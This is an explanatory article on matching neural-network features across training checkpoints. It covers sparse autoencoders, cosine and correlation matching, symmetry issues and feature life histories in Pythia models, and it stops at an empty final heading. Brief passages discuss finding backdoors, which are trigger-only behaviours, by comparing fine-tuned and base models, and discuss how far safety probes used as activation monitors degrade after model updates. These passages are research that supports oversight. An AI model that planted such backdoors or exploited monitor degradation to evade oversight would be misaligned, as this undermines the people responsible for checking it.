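# Re-identifying internal features of neural networks across training checkpoints without behavioural anchors

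## Features, checkpoints and behavioural anchors

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. As it learns, it develops internal patterns that stand for aspects of its input. For instance, a language model may develop a pattern that appears whenever the text is about court cases. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, call such a pattern a feature. Re-identifying a feature means finding it again in a copy of the same network saved earlier or later in training, when its weights were different. Researchers have not agreed on a test for whether a feature has been found again. Existing tests compare features by their direction, the inputs they respond to, their effect on the network's output, or other properties, and two tests can give different results for the same pair of features.

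Dating when a network learned a concept depends on such a test. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through the training of two small language models. In the smaller one, 37 of the 51 longest-lived features were already present after the first 1% of training, when the model still predicted text poorly. A different rule for matching features could have moved that date. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose, raises the same problem of matching features before and after. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, concluded that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and answer delimiters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,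 Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with their base versions to find, among other things, backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only on a trigger. Until someone supplies the trigger, researchers have to recognise the feature behind a backdoor by something other than the model's behaviour.

### Checkpoints, activations and neurons

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one moment of training. Much of the research uses Pythia, a suite of language models released for studying training. *Pythia* (2023) describes 154 checkpoints per model. The first is saved at step 0, when the weights are still random, and the next at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. After that, a checkpoint is saved every 1,000 steps until training ends at step 143,000.

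When a checkpoint processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In Pythia-70M, this vector has 512 entries. Most work on tracking features uses activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

A neuron, one hidden unit of a layer, is easy to follow across checkpoints because it keeps its number throughout training, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A much-cited neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual explanation, superposition. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network needs more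 features than that, it can use directions that overlap somewhat, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Each feature is then spread over many neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many features.

Researchers challenged that account in 2026. Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. However, inneratom-ai (2026) showed in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons per token, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) side with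 Cammarata in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* but accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The dispute matters less for tracking than it might seem, because even a perfectly interpretable neuron can change what it detects while keeping the same index. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

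### From activations to a dictionary

The standard alternative to neurons is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions out of many. In the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, it turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$ and the code back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

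$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The code has one entry per feature, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

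The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the code's entries, so it favours codes with few active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code. The full set of learned features is called the dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

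In a toy example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features: legal terms, with direction (1, 0); the digit 5, with (−0.5, 0.87); and words beginning with "w", with (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, the offsets are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The activation (−1, 1.73) has dot products of −1, 2 and −1 with the three directions, so the code is (0, 2, 0). Twice the "digit 5" direction rebuilds the activation exactly, so the loss of 0.2 comes entirely from the penalty.

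Now suppose a token is a legal term containing a 5, with both features present at strength 1. The activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rebuilds only half of the activation, and the loss rises to 0.35. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so features that occur together interfere, which is why superposition needs features to be rare.

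### The matching problem

The loss does not depend on how the features are numbered. Swapping "legal terms" and "the digit 5" in both the encoder and the decoder leaves every reconstruction and penalty unchanged, so $n$ features have $n!$ equivalent orderings. The ordering in a trained SAE depends on its random start, and so, to some extent, do the features it contains.

Suppose a researcher trains a second SAE on a later checkpoint. Feature 3 might now represent legal terms, with a direction 30 degrees away from the old one, while feature 1 fires only on the word "court". Nothing in either dictionary shows which entries correspond to each other. Du and colleagues state that a feature at step 0 has no relationship to the feature with the same number at step 600.

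Using one checkpoint's dictionary throughout does not solve the numbering problem. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried both separate dictionaries and a single one on the readout of Pythia-160M, the model's last matrix, which turns its final hidden state into a score for each token. Thirty-two SAEs, each trained on its own checkpoint, had no common numbering of features, and one trained on the last checkpoint failed on the early ones. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from several checkpoints at once, so each feature has the same number in all of them.

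Two checkpoints of one run are still much easier to compare than two networks trained from different seeds. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists changes to a transformer's weights that do not change its function. One can shuffle a layer's hidden neurons if one reorders the next weight matrix to match. One can also rotate the whole residual stream, after some rewriting of the normalisation layers, if one adjusts the surrounding weights to compensate. Training from a new seed can produce any of these equivalent arrangements. In practice some axes do become special, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes to Adam, the usual training algorithm, but this does not align separate runs. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted the best rotation between the activations of separately trained Pythia-70M models. The distance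 between the fitted rotation and no rotation at all averaged 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation.

No such reshuffling happens between steps of a single run. Each step updates the weights left by the previous one, so entry 7 of the residual stream, for example, remains the same entry throughout. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that a small enough learning rate makes the change in an activation from a single step arbitrarily small, provided that gradients are bounded and the layer depends smoothly on its weights. A researcher can therefore measure the angle between directions from two checkpoints without first aligning the networks.

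Features can move even when checkpoints share a common set of axes, because small changes add up over training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70M run, McCann measured a distance of 16.81. This corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.72 between an axis and its rotated position, where 1 would mean no movement and a random rotation would give about 0. An SAE carried between these checkpoints reconstructed activations worse than a constant guess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly warns that representations at different checkpoints may occupy different bases. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the direction that separates two kinds of input before and after reinforcement learning and found a mean cosine of 0.45.

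### Behavioural anchors and four grades of evidence

To match features across checkpoints, a researcher has to hold something fixed. One option is a behavioural anchor, which is evidence from the network's outputs, observed or under intervention, that establishes which internal feature is which. The phrase is a description, not an established term in the literature.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that fires on apostrophes. When they ablate it (remove its contribution and let the rest of the network run), the token "s" has the largest drop in score. Searching another checkpoint for the feature whose removal suppresses "s" relies on a behavioural anchor, while searching for a feature that fires on the same apostrophes does not.

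The evidence comes in four grades, each of which takes in more of the network's working than the one before:

1. Weights alone. The researcher compares stored numbers and runs no text. Theus and colleagues pair neurons in this way when their incoming and outgoing weights are alike.
2. Activations on shared inputs. The same text goes through both checkpoints, and the researcher compares the responses. Stecher and colleagues correlate firing patterns over 20,000 token positions and accept a match at a correlation of 0.5 or more.
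3. Effects on later layers. The researcher changes a feature and records what happens deeper in the network, short of the output. Cunningham and colleagues trace in this way which features in earlier layers cause a later one to activate.
4. Effects on outputs. The researcher records what the network predicts, or how its loss changes under an intervention. Theus and colleagues also have a method of this grade, which adjusts the alignment of two networks until the task loss is low.

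Only evidence of the fourth grade is behavioural, but the grades overlap. Comparing two decoder directions looks like first-grade evidence because it requires no text, but the SAEs learned those directions from activations. In the last layer, the third grade is close to the fourth because only the readout remains. Behaviour can also enter before any matching starts. Gao and colleagues judge an SAE partly by how much the language model's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, so a matching method that never uses outputs may still depend on a dictionary that someone used outputs to choose.

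Shared inputs also anchor features, but at the network's input rather than its output. They link a feature to the text that activates it, and this evidence would be the same if the network's readout were removed. The reliability of the link depends on the sample of text, since two features that activate alike on 20,000 tokens of English may activate differently on Python code.

### Three questions about sameness

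"Is this the same feature?" can mean at least three things: whether two features are similar, whether one is the continuation of the other, and whether they represent the same thing.

Similarity between features is a matter of degree and depends on the measure. In the Pythia models that Stecher and colleagues studied, the firing patterns of long-lived features at step 1,000 already correlated highly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to the final ones. Features of unrelated networks can also be similar.

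Continuation requires a shared training history, so it cannot hold between features of separately trained networks. Unlike similarity, it is also transitive. If a feature's direction rotates by 9 degrees in the same plane between each checkpoint and the next, neighbouring versions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. After ten such rotations, the feature is at right angles to its original direction, but it may well still be a continuation of the original feature.

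Continuity between two features does not establish that they represent the same thing. Xu and colleagues start each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one so that a feature keeps its number, but some of their features still move from one token or topic to another. Information can also remain readable from a model's activations while the neurons that respond most to it change. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) recorded which neurons responded most to each of 169 Python grammar constructs over a model's training on two trillion tokens. For the constructs whose neurons Wilam later removed as a test, only 14% of the neurons in the set at 84 billion tokens were still in it at the end of training. A simple classifier could still identify the constructs from the activations with a median accuracy above 99% at all three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran it.

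## Matching by direction

The most direct way to match features is to compare their decoder directions. By this criterion, a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at another if their two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If the "legal terms" feature from the earlier toy example turns by 30 degrees between checkpoints, its two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

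### Pairing two dictionaries

A researcher with two dictionaries can fill a table with the cosine of every pair of features, but still needs a rule for turning the table into matches. Best-match search takes each old feature in turn and picks the new feature with the highest cosine. One-to-one assignment, or Hungarian matching (after the algorithm that solves it), looks for the pairing of the two whole dictionaries with the highest total cosine and uses no feature twice. The two rules can disagree even for very small dictionaries:

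| | New feature X | New feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Old feature B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best-match search pairs the earlier features A and B with the same later feature, X. One-to-one assignment pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total similarity of 1.5, because pairing A with X and B with Y would total only 1.0. If training merged A and B into X, best-match search is right and the link between A and Y is an artefact. If A and B are still separate features, best-match search has matched one of them incorrectly. When the dictionaries are the same size, one-to-one assignment also finds a match for every feature, even one that has vanished, so researchers need to discard pairs below a similarity threshold.

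Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, carried out this kind of matching from weights alone. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the reordering $\pi$ of one dictionary that minimises the total squared distance between paired decoder columns:

$$\sum_k \|a_k - b_{\pi(k)}\|^2 = \sum_k \|a_k\|^2 + \sum_k \|b_k\|^2 - 2\sum_k a_k \cdot b_{\pi(k)}$$

Reordering changes only the last sum, so the best pairing is the one with the largest total dot product. If every column has length 1, this total is the sum of the cosine similarities.

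Balagansky and colleagues tested the method between layers of the finished Gemma 2 model, not between checkpoints. In the SAEs they used, each feature stays at zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, and these thresholds grow with the activations from layer to layer. The method therefore multiplies each feature's decoder column by its threshold and divides its encoder weights by the same number. The SAE's output stays the same, but each column's length now reflects the scale of its layer, so the matching accounts for size as well as direction.

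Balagansky and colleagues checked the matches by asking a language model whether written descriptions of the paired features had the same meaning. Pairs with small distances tended to agree in meaning, and the rescaling improved agreement. Decoder weights alone worked about as well as decoder and encoder weights together, while encoder weights alone gave poor matches. In the first layers, however, almost no pairs had the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after the tenth layer. They suspect that early features are more polysemantic, and note that the early SAEs differ in how many features are active at once. The assignment still paired every feature in those layers, so a complete pairing is not evidence that the features correspond.

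### The match that chance alone would give

Whether a cosine of 0.3 is high depends on the number of dimensions and the number of candidates. The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the first axis lies along the fixed vector, the cosine is the random vector's first entry. The squares of the random vector's $d$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's residual stream, the typical size is 0.036.

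The best match among $K$ random vectors is higher. When $d$ is large, the chance that any one of them has a cosine above $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, so about $K e^{-dt^2/2}$ of them do. The best match lies near the value of $t$ at which this number drops to one:

$$K e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{d}}$$

For $K$ = 2,048 and $d$ = 768, this gives 0.14, which is slightly too high; a more exact calculation gives about 0.12. One-to-one assignment cannot raise the average, because no feature can do better than its best match. The baseline grows slowly with dictionary size, reaching only 0.17 for 98,304 features in the same space.

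Beating this baseline shows that two directions are related, but not that they are the same. *Beyond Fixed Directions* measured a mean cosine of 0.45 between directions before and after reinforcement learning, which is far above chance for a large model but corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees.

The formula also assumes that directions are spread evenly, but trained directions are not. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, found that activations in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M vary about 380 times as much along their strongest direction as on average. Decoder directions from unrelated dictionaries may cluster around these high-variance directions, so 0.14 is a minimum for two trained dictionaries.

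### An SAE whose directions barely moved

Yang also used decoder matching to follow a single SAE through its own training. The language model, Pythia-160M, stayed frozen, and only the SAE's 2,048 features changed. Matching features one-to-one between consecutive SAE checkpoints gave cosines between 0.984 and 1.000 throughout training. Even the random starting dictionary and the finished one matched at 0.895, an angle of about 26 degrees, yet the features' firing patterns changed almost completely. Yang concluded that decoder directions give no information about which feature is which.

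Yang offers two explanations for the high cosines. One is that the directions move little, because training resets the decoder columns to length 1 about every 200 steps and the updates in between are small. The other is that when a dictionary has many more features than dimensions, two sets of random unit vectors supposedly allow a near-perfect pairing, because each vector has a close match among so many candidates.

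The random baseline rules out redundancy as an explanation. With 2,048 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best match is about 0.14, and a dictionary would need more than $10^{260}$ features to reach 0.895 by chance. Crowding among the trained directions does not explain the match either, because the starting dictionary was random. A random vector is equally unlikely to lie close to any given direction, whether or not other trained features are nearby.

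The remaining explanation is that the columns moved little, though not quite for the reasons given. Resetting a column to length 1 does not change its direction, and small updates can add up. At the learning rate that Yang lists, 0.0003, the Adam optimiser can change each weight by about that amount per step, while a typical entry of a unit vector in 768 dimensions is 0.036. A few hundred steps in a consistent direction could have turned a column a long way, so the gradients evidently were not that consistent.

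The high cosines therefore correctly show that the columns stayed close to where they started. But a feature can keep nearly the same decoder direction while its encoder learns to activate it on quite different tokens, so a high cosine alone does not establish that the feature is the same. Features within one dictionary can also be close in direction without being duplicates. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) occasionally found very active features that shared a direction and a general meaning but had slightly different firing patterns.

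### The turn around step 1,000

A low cosine is just as hard to interpret. Ge and colleagues trained a crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, with a separate decoder direction for each of its 98,304 features at every checkpoint. For most of the features they analysed, the directions before about step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those after it. The directions then rotated more gradually, and at the end of training they still had a notable cosine with those just after about step 1,000.

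After such a turn, a feature's correct partner would have a cosine near 0 with it, while the best of 98,304 unrelated candidates would have about 0.17 by chance. Choosing the match with the highest cosine would therefore select an unrelated feature, and a researcher who relied on this method would wrongly conclude that the old features had died and new ones had replaced them.

We can say that a feature rotated only if we have already identified it by something other than its direction. Ge and colleagues could do this because a crosscoder feature activates with the same strength on a given input at every checkpoint. Direction can then be used to describe how the feature changed, but not as evidence that it is the same feature.

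Some of this apparent turning may be features coming into existence. Most of the measured features began to form around step 1,000, and the crosscoder's training objective shrinks a feature's decoder vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. The direction of a vector close to zero means little. Real turning probably occurs too, since the long-lived features that Stecher and colleagues followed changed far more in direction than in firing pattern after step 1,000.

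### Permutations and rotations

The axes of a network and the numbering of its neurons are partly arbitrary, which limits what a comparison of directions can show. For neurons, the reason is permutation symmetry, one of the rearrangements that Theus and colleagues list. Suppose a layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

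$$W_2 P^{\top} \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^{\top} P\, \sigma(W_1 x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x)$$

The output is the same for all $n!$ orderings of a layer's $n$ neurons.

Training does not favour any particular ordering of the neurons, because the update to a neuron depends on its weights and not on its number. If two runs use the same data in the same order, and their starting weights differ only by a swap of neurons 3 and 7, the finished networks will differ by the same swap. The seed therefore determines which neuron gets which number, and nothing connects neuron 7 of one run with neuron 7 of another. Within a run, a neuron keeps its number from step to step. Before comparing neurons from separate runs, a researcher has to find the right permutation, which Balagansky and colleagues note is much the same problem as matching features.

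Rotation causes a different difficulty. Suppose training rotated the whole activation space by $Q$ and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate. Every feature direction $a$ would become $Qa$. The angles between features would stay the same, because $(Qa)\cdot(Qb) = a \cdot b$ for any two features $a$ and $b$, but the cosine between each feature and its earlier self would fall.

The features in the toy dictionary point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If the plane turns by 90 degrees, every feature is at right angles to its earlier direction, even though the relations between the features haven't changed. A turn of 120 degrees is worse because it moves each feature exactly to where another used to be. "Legal terms" moves to the old direction of "the digit 5", "the digit 5" to that of words beginning with "w", and those words to that of "legal terms". Direction matching then pairs every feature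 with the wrong one, with a perfect cosine of 1.

Real training falls somewhere in between. In the Pythia-70M run that McCann measured, a feature that only rotated with the space would have a cosine of about 0.72 with its earlier direction, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject many features that a threshold of 0.6 would accept. A researcher can fit the rotation and undo it before matching, but fitting it requires activations from both checkpoints on the same text, so the comparison no longer uses only the weights.

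### Probes and steering vectors after further training

Researchers also use directions that do not come from a dictionary. A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept by taking the dot product of an activation with a learned direction. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept. Researchers who fit either one at one checkpoint and reuse it at a later one assume that the concept still has the same direction.

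A probe can keep working after its concept's direction has turned a long way. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. If the means of the positive and negative examples lie three standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, with equal noise in every direction, the AUC is 0.98. If the difference between the means then turns until its cosine with the probe is 0.72, the AUC falls only to 0.94, and at a cosine of 0.45 it is still 0.83. The loss can be larger when the noise is uneven across directions.

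Even so, fine-tuning often degrades probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related concepts on two models and tested them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the base model had also been quantised (its weights stored at lower precision). Quantisation alone caused such a drop in only 1% to 3% of cases. Across all updates, the AUC fell this much in 57% of cases for personal-information probes and 8% for refusal probes. The choice of updates may explain part of this gap, since some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled personal information.

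In most cases the information had moved rather than disappeared. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated activations back to the original ones, then applied the old probes to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since recovering half the loss or reaching an AUC of 0.70 counted as a repair, but the personal-information probes recovered almost completely. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse.

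Continued training can do more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. An affine map, which can stretch and shift the space as well as rotate it, restored them in all nine cases, but rotation alone recovered only about half of the drop. Undoing a rotation before comparing decoder directions would therefore have left part of the change in place.

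Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that refitting a probe during reinforcement learning on code recovered only part of its lost accuracy. The probe identifies which task a prompt has assigned to a given name. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so nearly half of the drop remained after refitting. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison does not separate rotation from loss of information.

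One apparent counterexample relies on a nonlinear probe rather than a single direction. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and probes from earlier checkpoints also worked on later ones. Their best probe, a small nonlinear network that read many layers, reached an average AUC of 0.79 on the checkpoint it was trained on, compared with only 0.58 for a linear probe.

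The evidence for steering vectors is thinner and less encouraging. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes the direction that controls refusal, and that the base model's direction has limited effect in the post-trained model. An earlier study that it cites successfully transferred a refusal vector the other way, from an instruction-tuned model to the base model. Cosine similarity cannot explain this difference, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. A steering vector's effect depends on the weights that process it as well as on its direction. These tests also rely on a behavioural anchor, because researchers judge steering by the model's output.

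A concept may have more than one direction, even at a single checkpoint. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. When they used a fitted linear map to move directions between different language models, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. Since such a map can carry a probe between different models, using one to make an old probe work at a later checkpoint does not show that the later feature continues the earlier one.

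## Matching by firing pattern

If training rotates the activation space and a feature's encoder turns with it, the feature gets a new direction but still responds to the same text. Matching by firing pattern therefore treats two features as the same if they are active on the same inputs to the same degree. The method needs only a fixed set of inputs to run through both checkpoints, so it also works between layers and between networks trained from different seeds.

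### From correlations to births and deaths

Suppose a researcher runs the same $n$ tokens through two checkpoints. Feature $u$ of the earlier dictionary has activation $a_u(s)$ on token $s$, and feature $v$ of the later dictionary has activation $b_v(s)$. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, in which bars stand for averages over the sample:

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s (a_u(s) - \bar a_u)(b_v(s) - \bar b_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_u(s) - \bar a_u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_s (b_v(s) - \bar b_v)^2}}$$

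A feature that becomes twice as strong on every token still has a correlation of 1 with its earlier self, so "to the same degree" refers to relative strength. Li, Yosinski and colleagues chose correlation for this reason in *Convergent Learning* (2015), where they compared the units of separately trained image networks. They repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

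As in direction matching, the remaining steps are a one-to-one assignment and a threshold. The assignment maximises total correlation, and Stecher and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. They count an earlier feature with no accepted partner as a death and a later feature without one as a birth. A chain of accepted matches forms a lineage.

Here is a small example with three features at each checkpoint and six tokens:

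| | court | judge | 5 | 7 | water | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Later X | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Later Y | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For B and X, the averages are 0.5 and 0.67. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is $\sqrt{7.5 \times 5.33} = 6.32$, so the correlation is 0.63. The full set of correlations is:

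| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | 0.93 | −0.32 |
| B | 0.63 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| C | −0.32 | −0.29 | −0.20 |

The best assignment pairs A with Y, B with X and C with Z. The first two pairs pass the threshold. The third does not, so C counts as having died and Z as newly born. With a threshold of 0.7, B would also count as having died and X as newly born, although a reader of the first table might say that the "digit 5" feature had broadened to include 7.

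A death can also result from a change in how many features cover a topic. Li and colleagues give the example of one network with six units for human faces and another with five. One-to-one assignment leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. That pair would fall below the threshold and count as a death, even though both networks represent faces.

### How high a correlation should be

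Chance almost never produces a correlation of 0.5 between features that fire reasonably often. Two unrelated features that each fire on 100 of 20,000 tokens share 0.5 tokens on average, whereas a correlation of 0.5 requires about 50 shared tokens if their activation strengths are similar. The greater risk is that a related but different feature passes the threshold.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses a stricter baseline for neurons. It computes a neuron's excess correlation, which is its highest correlation with any neuron in another network minus its highest correlation with any unit in a randomly rotated copy of that network's layer. The rotated copy contains the same information along arbitrary axes, so excess correlation is high only if the other network has an individual neuron that responds to the same inputs. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 model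 had an excess correlation above 0.5, and the paper states that there is no principled threshold.

The choice of threshold can change the results several times over. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the measure to five smaller GPT-2 models at three checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, 11.3% of neurons counted as universal with a threshold of 0.4, but only 2.4% with 0.6. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, but their firing patterns may have changed, because a neuron can start detecting something else and match a different neuron in the other network.

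In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) kept the language model fixed, training SAEs from different seeds on the same GPT-2 activations, and matched features across SAEs by their highest correlation. The share of features with a match fell from 83.8% at a correlation threshold of 0.5 to 59.4% at 0.7 and 23.0% at 0.9. Shuffled activations produced no matches near 0.9, so chance does not explain the pairs that passed that threshold.

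In one of Yeung's examples, a feature for phrases such as "increase of" had a correlation of 0.47 with its best match in a retrained SAE, a coarser feature for "of" and "fall of". This pair narrowly fails a threshold of 0.5, so pairs that narrowly pass may be no closer in meaning.

### Life histories in two Pythia models

*Sparse Features Through Time* (Inglis, 2024), a four-week course project, was an early attempt to follow SAE features through training. Inglis matched features between SAEs trained on different checkpoints of Pythia-70M and reported that the matching was reliable. Simpler features appeared early in training and more complex ones later.

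Stecher and colleagues carried out a much larger study on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained an independent TopK SAE for each of four layers in each model at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). Each SAE had 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, with 32 active at a time. When matching features between consecutive checkpoints, they considered only those active on at least 100 of the 20,000 sampled token positions (0.5%). At the end of training, 2,408 of the nearly 200,000 features across the four layers of Pythia-160M met this threshold, so the life histories describe the roughly 1% of features that fire most often.

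Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Part of this difference comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. The second interval is nine times as long as the first, and later ones are longer still, so a constant number of failed matches per interval would look like a falling rate. The raw counts also fell. Births, weighted by the number of tokens on which each new feature fires, dropped about eightfold from the first interval to the second in the smaller model and fivefold in the larger one.

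The study mainly concerns long-lived features, which it calls persistent carriers. A lineage qualifies if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 such features, and 37 of them were already present at step 1,000. Pythia-410M had 49, and 29 of them were already present at that step. These features range from word endings in early layers to discourse markers such as "Although" and "However" in later ones.

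The definition partly guarantees that features appear early, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 cannot be present at four checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues report that the result becomes stronger under stricter definitions. They also report that every feature present at all six checkpoints existed by step 1,000, which is true by definition because step 1,000 is one of the six. The informative result is that, under the looser rule, most of the features date from step 1,000 rather than step 10,000 or 40,000.

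About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active at step 0, when the weights were random. This is possible because even an untrained network gives each token its own embedding, so a dictionary can contain features that respond to particular tokens.

### Firing patterns settle before directions

The persistent features' firing patterns were already close to their final form at step 1,000 and changed little after that. By then, the difference in firing patterns between consecutive checkpoints had dropped to about its final level. The features' decoder directions, however, kept changing until the end of training.

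Stecher and colleagues selected features in a way that favours this result. Each feature had to pass several correlation tests on its firing pattern, but none on its direction. If a feature had kept its direction but changed its firing pattern, they would have counted it as dead and excluded it from the comparison. The features of the SAE that Yang followed changed in this way, keeping their directions while their firing patterns changed.

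Selection probably does not explain the whole result. The tests required a correlation of only 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints, and correlations can decay along a chain of matches, so passing the tests does not guarantee a high correlation between the first and last checkpoints. Xu and colleagues tracked features by a different method and also found that directions kept drifting after features had acquired their meaning, and stabilised fully only late in training.

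Features that fire broadly are much more likely to survive than features that fire narrowly. Stecher and colleagues divided the features at step 1,000 into quarters by the entropy of their firing patterns, which measures how widely their activity is spread over tokens. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. In the larger model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

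These rates are hard to reconcile with the number of persistent features. The smaller model had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, and 43% of a quarter of them would be about 340 survivors, but only 37 persistent features date back that far. According to an appendix, persistent features are also "root-level", meaning that their firing patterns contain those of many narrower features. This extra condition may explain the gap.

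Early firing patterns also partly predicted which features would persist. A classifier that used only properties from step 1,000 ranked a future persistent feature above another feature in about four of five comparisons. It was much less useful for picking out individual features, since only 4 of its top 37 candidates in the smaller model were correct.

### A mass death that was not one

Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in layer 11 of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39. Under the matching rules, most of the layer's features had died, yet the model's validation loss kept improving. Stecher and colleagues traced the drop to two changes in the activations. The few unusually large entries in the residual stream disappeared, and most of the variation became concentrated in about 13 dimensions.

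The surviving dictionary features fired on every token and described the layer badly. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE for ten times as long only increased the number of active features from 37 to 38. The matching therefore showed that this kind of SAE could no longer describe the layer with separate features, which does not necessarily mean that the network lost hundreds of features.

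### Ablating the persistent features

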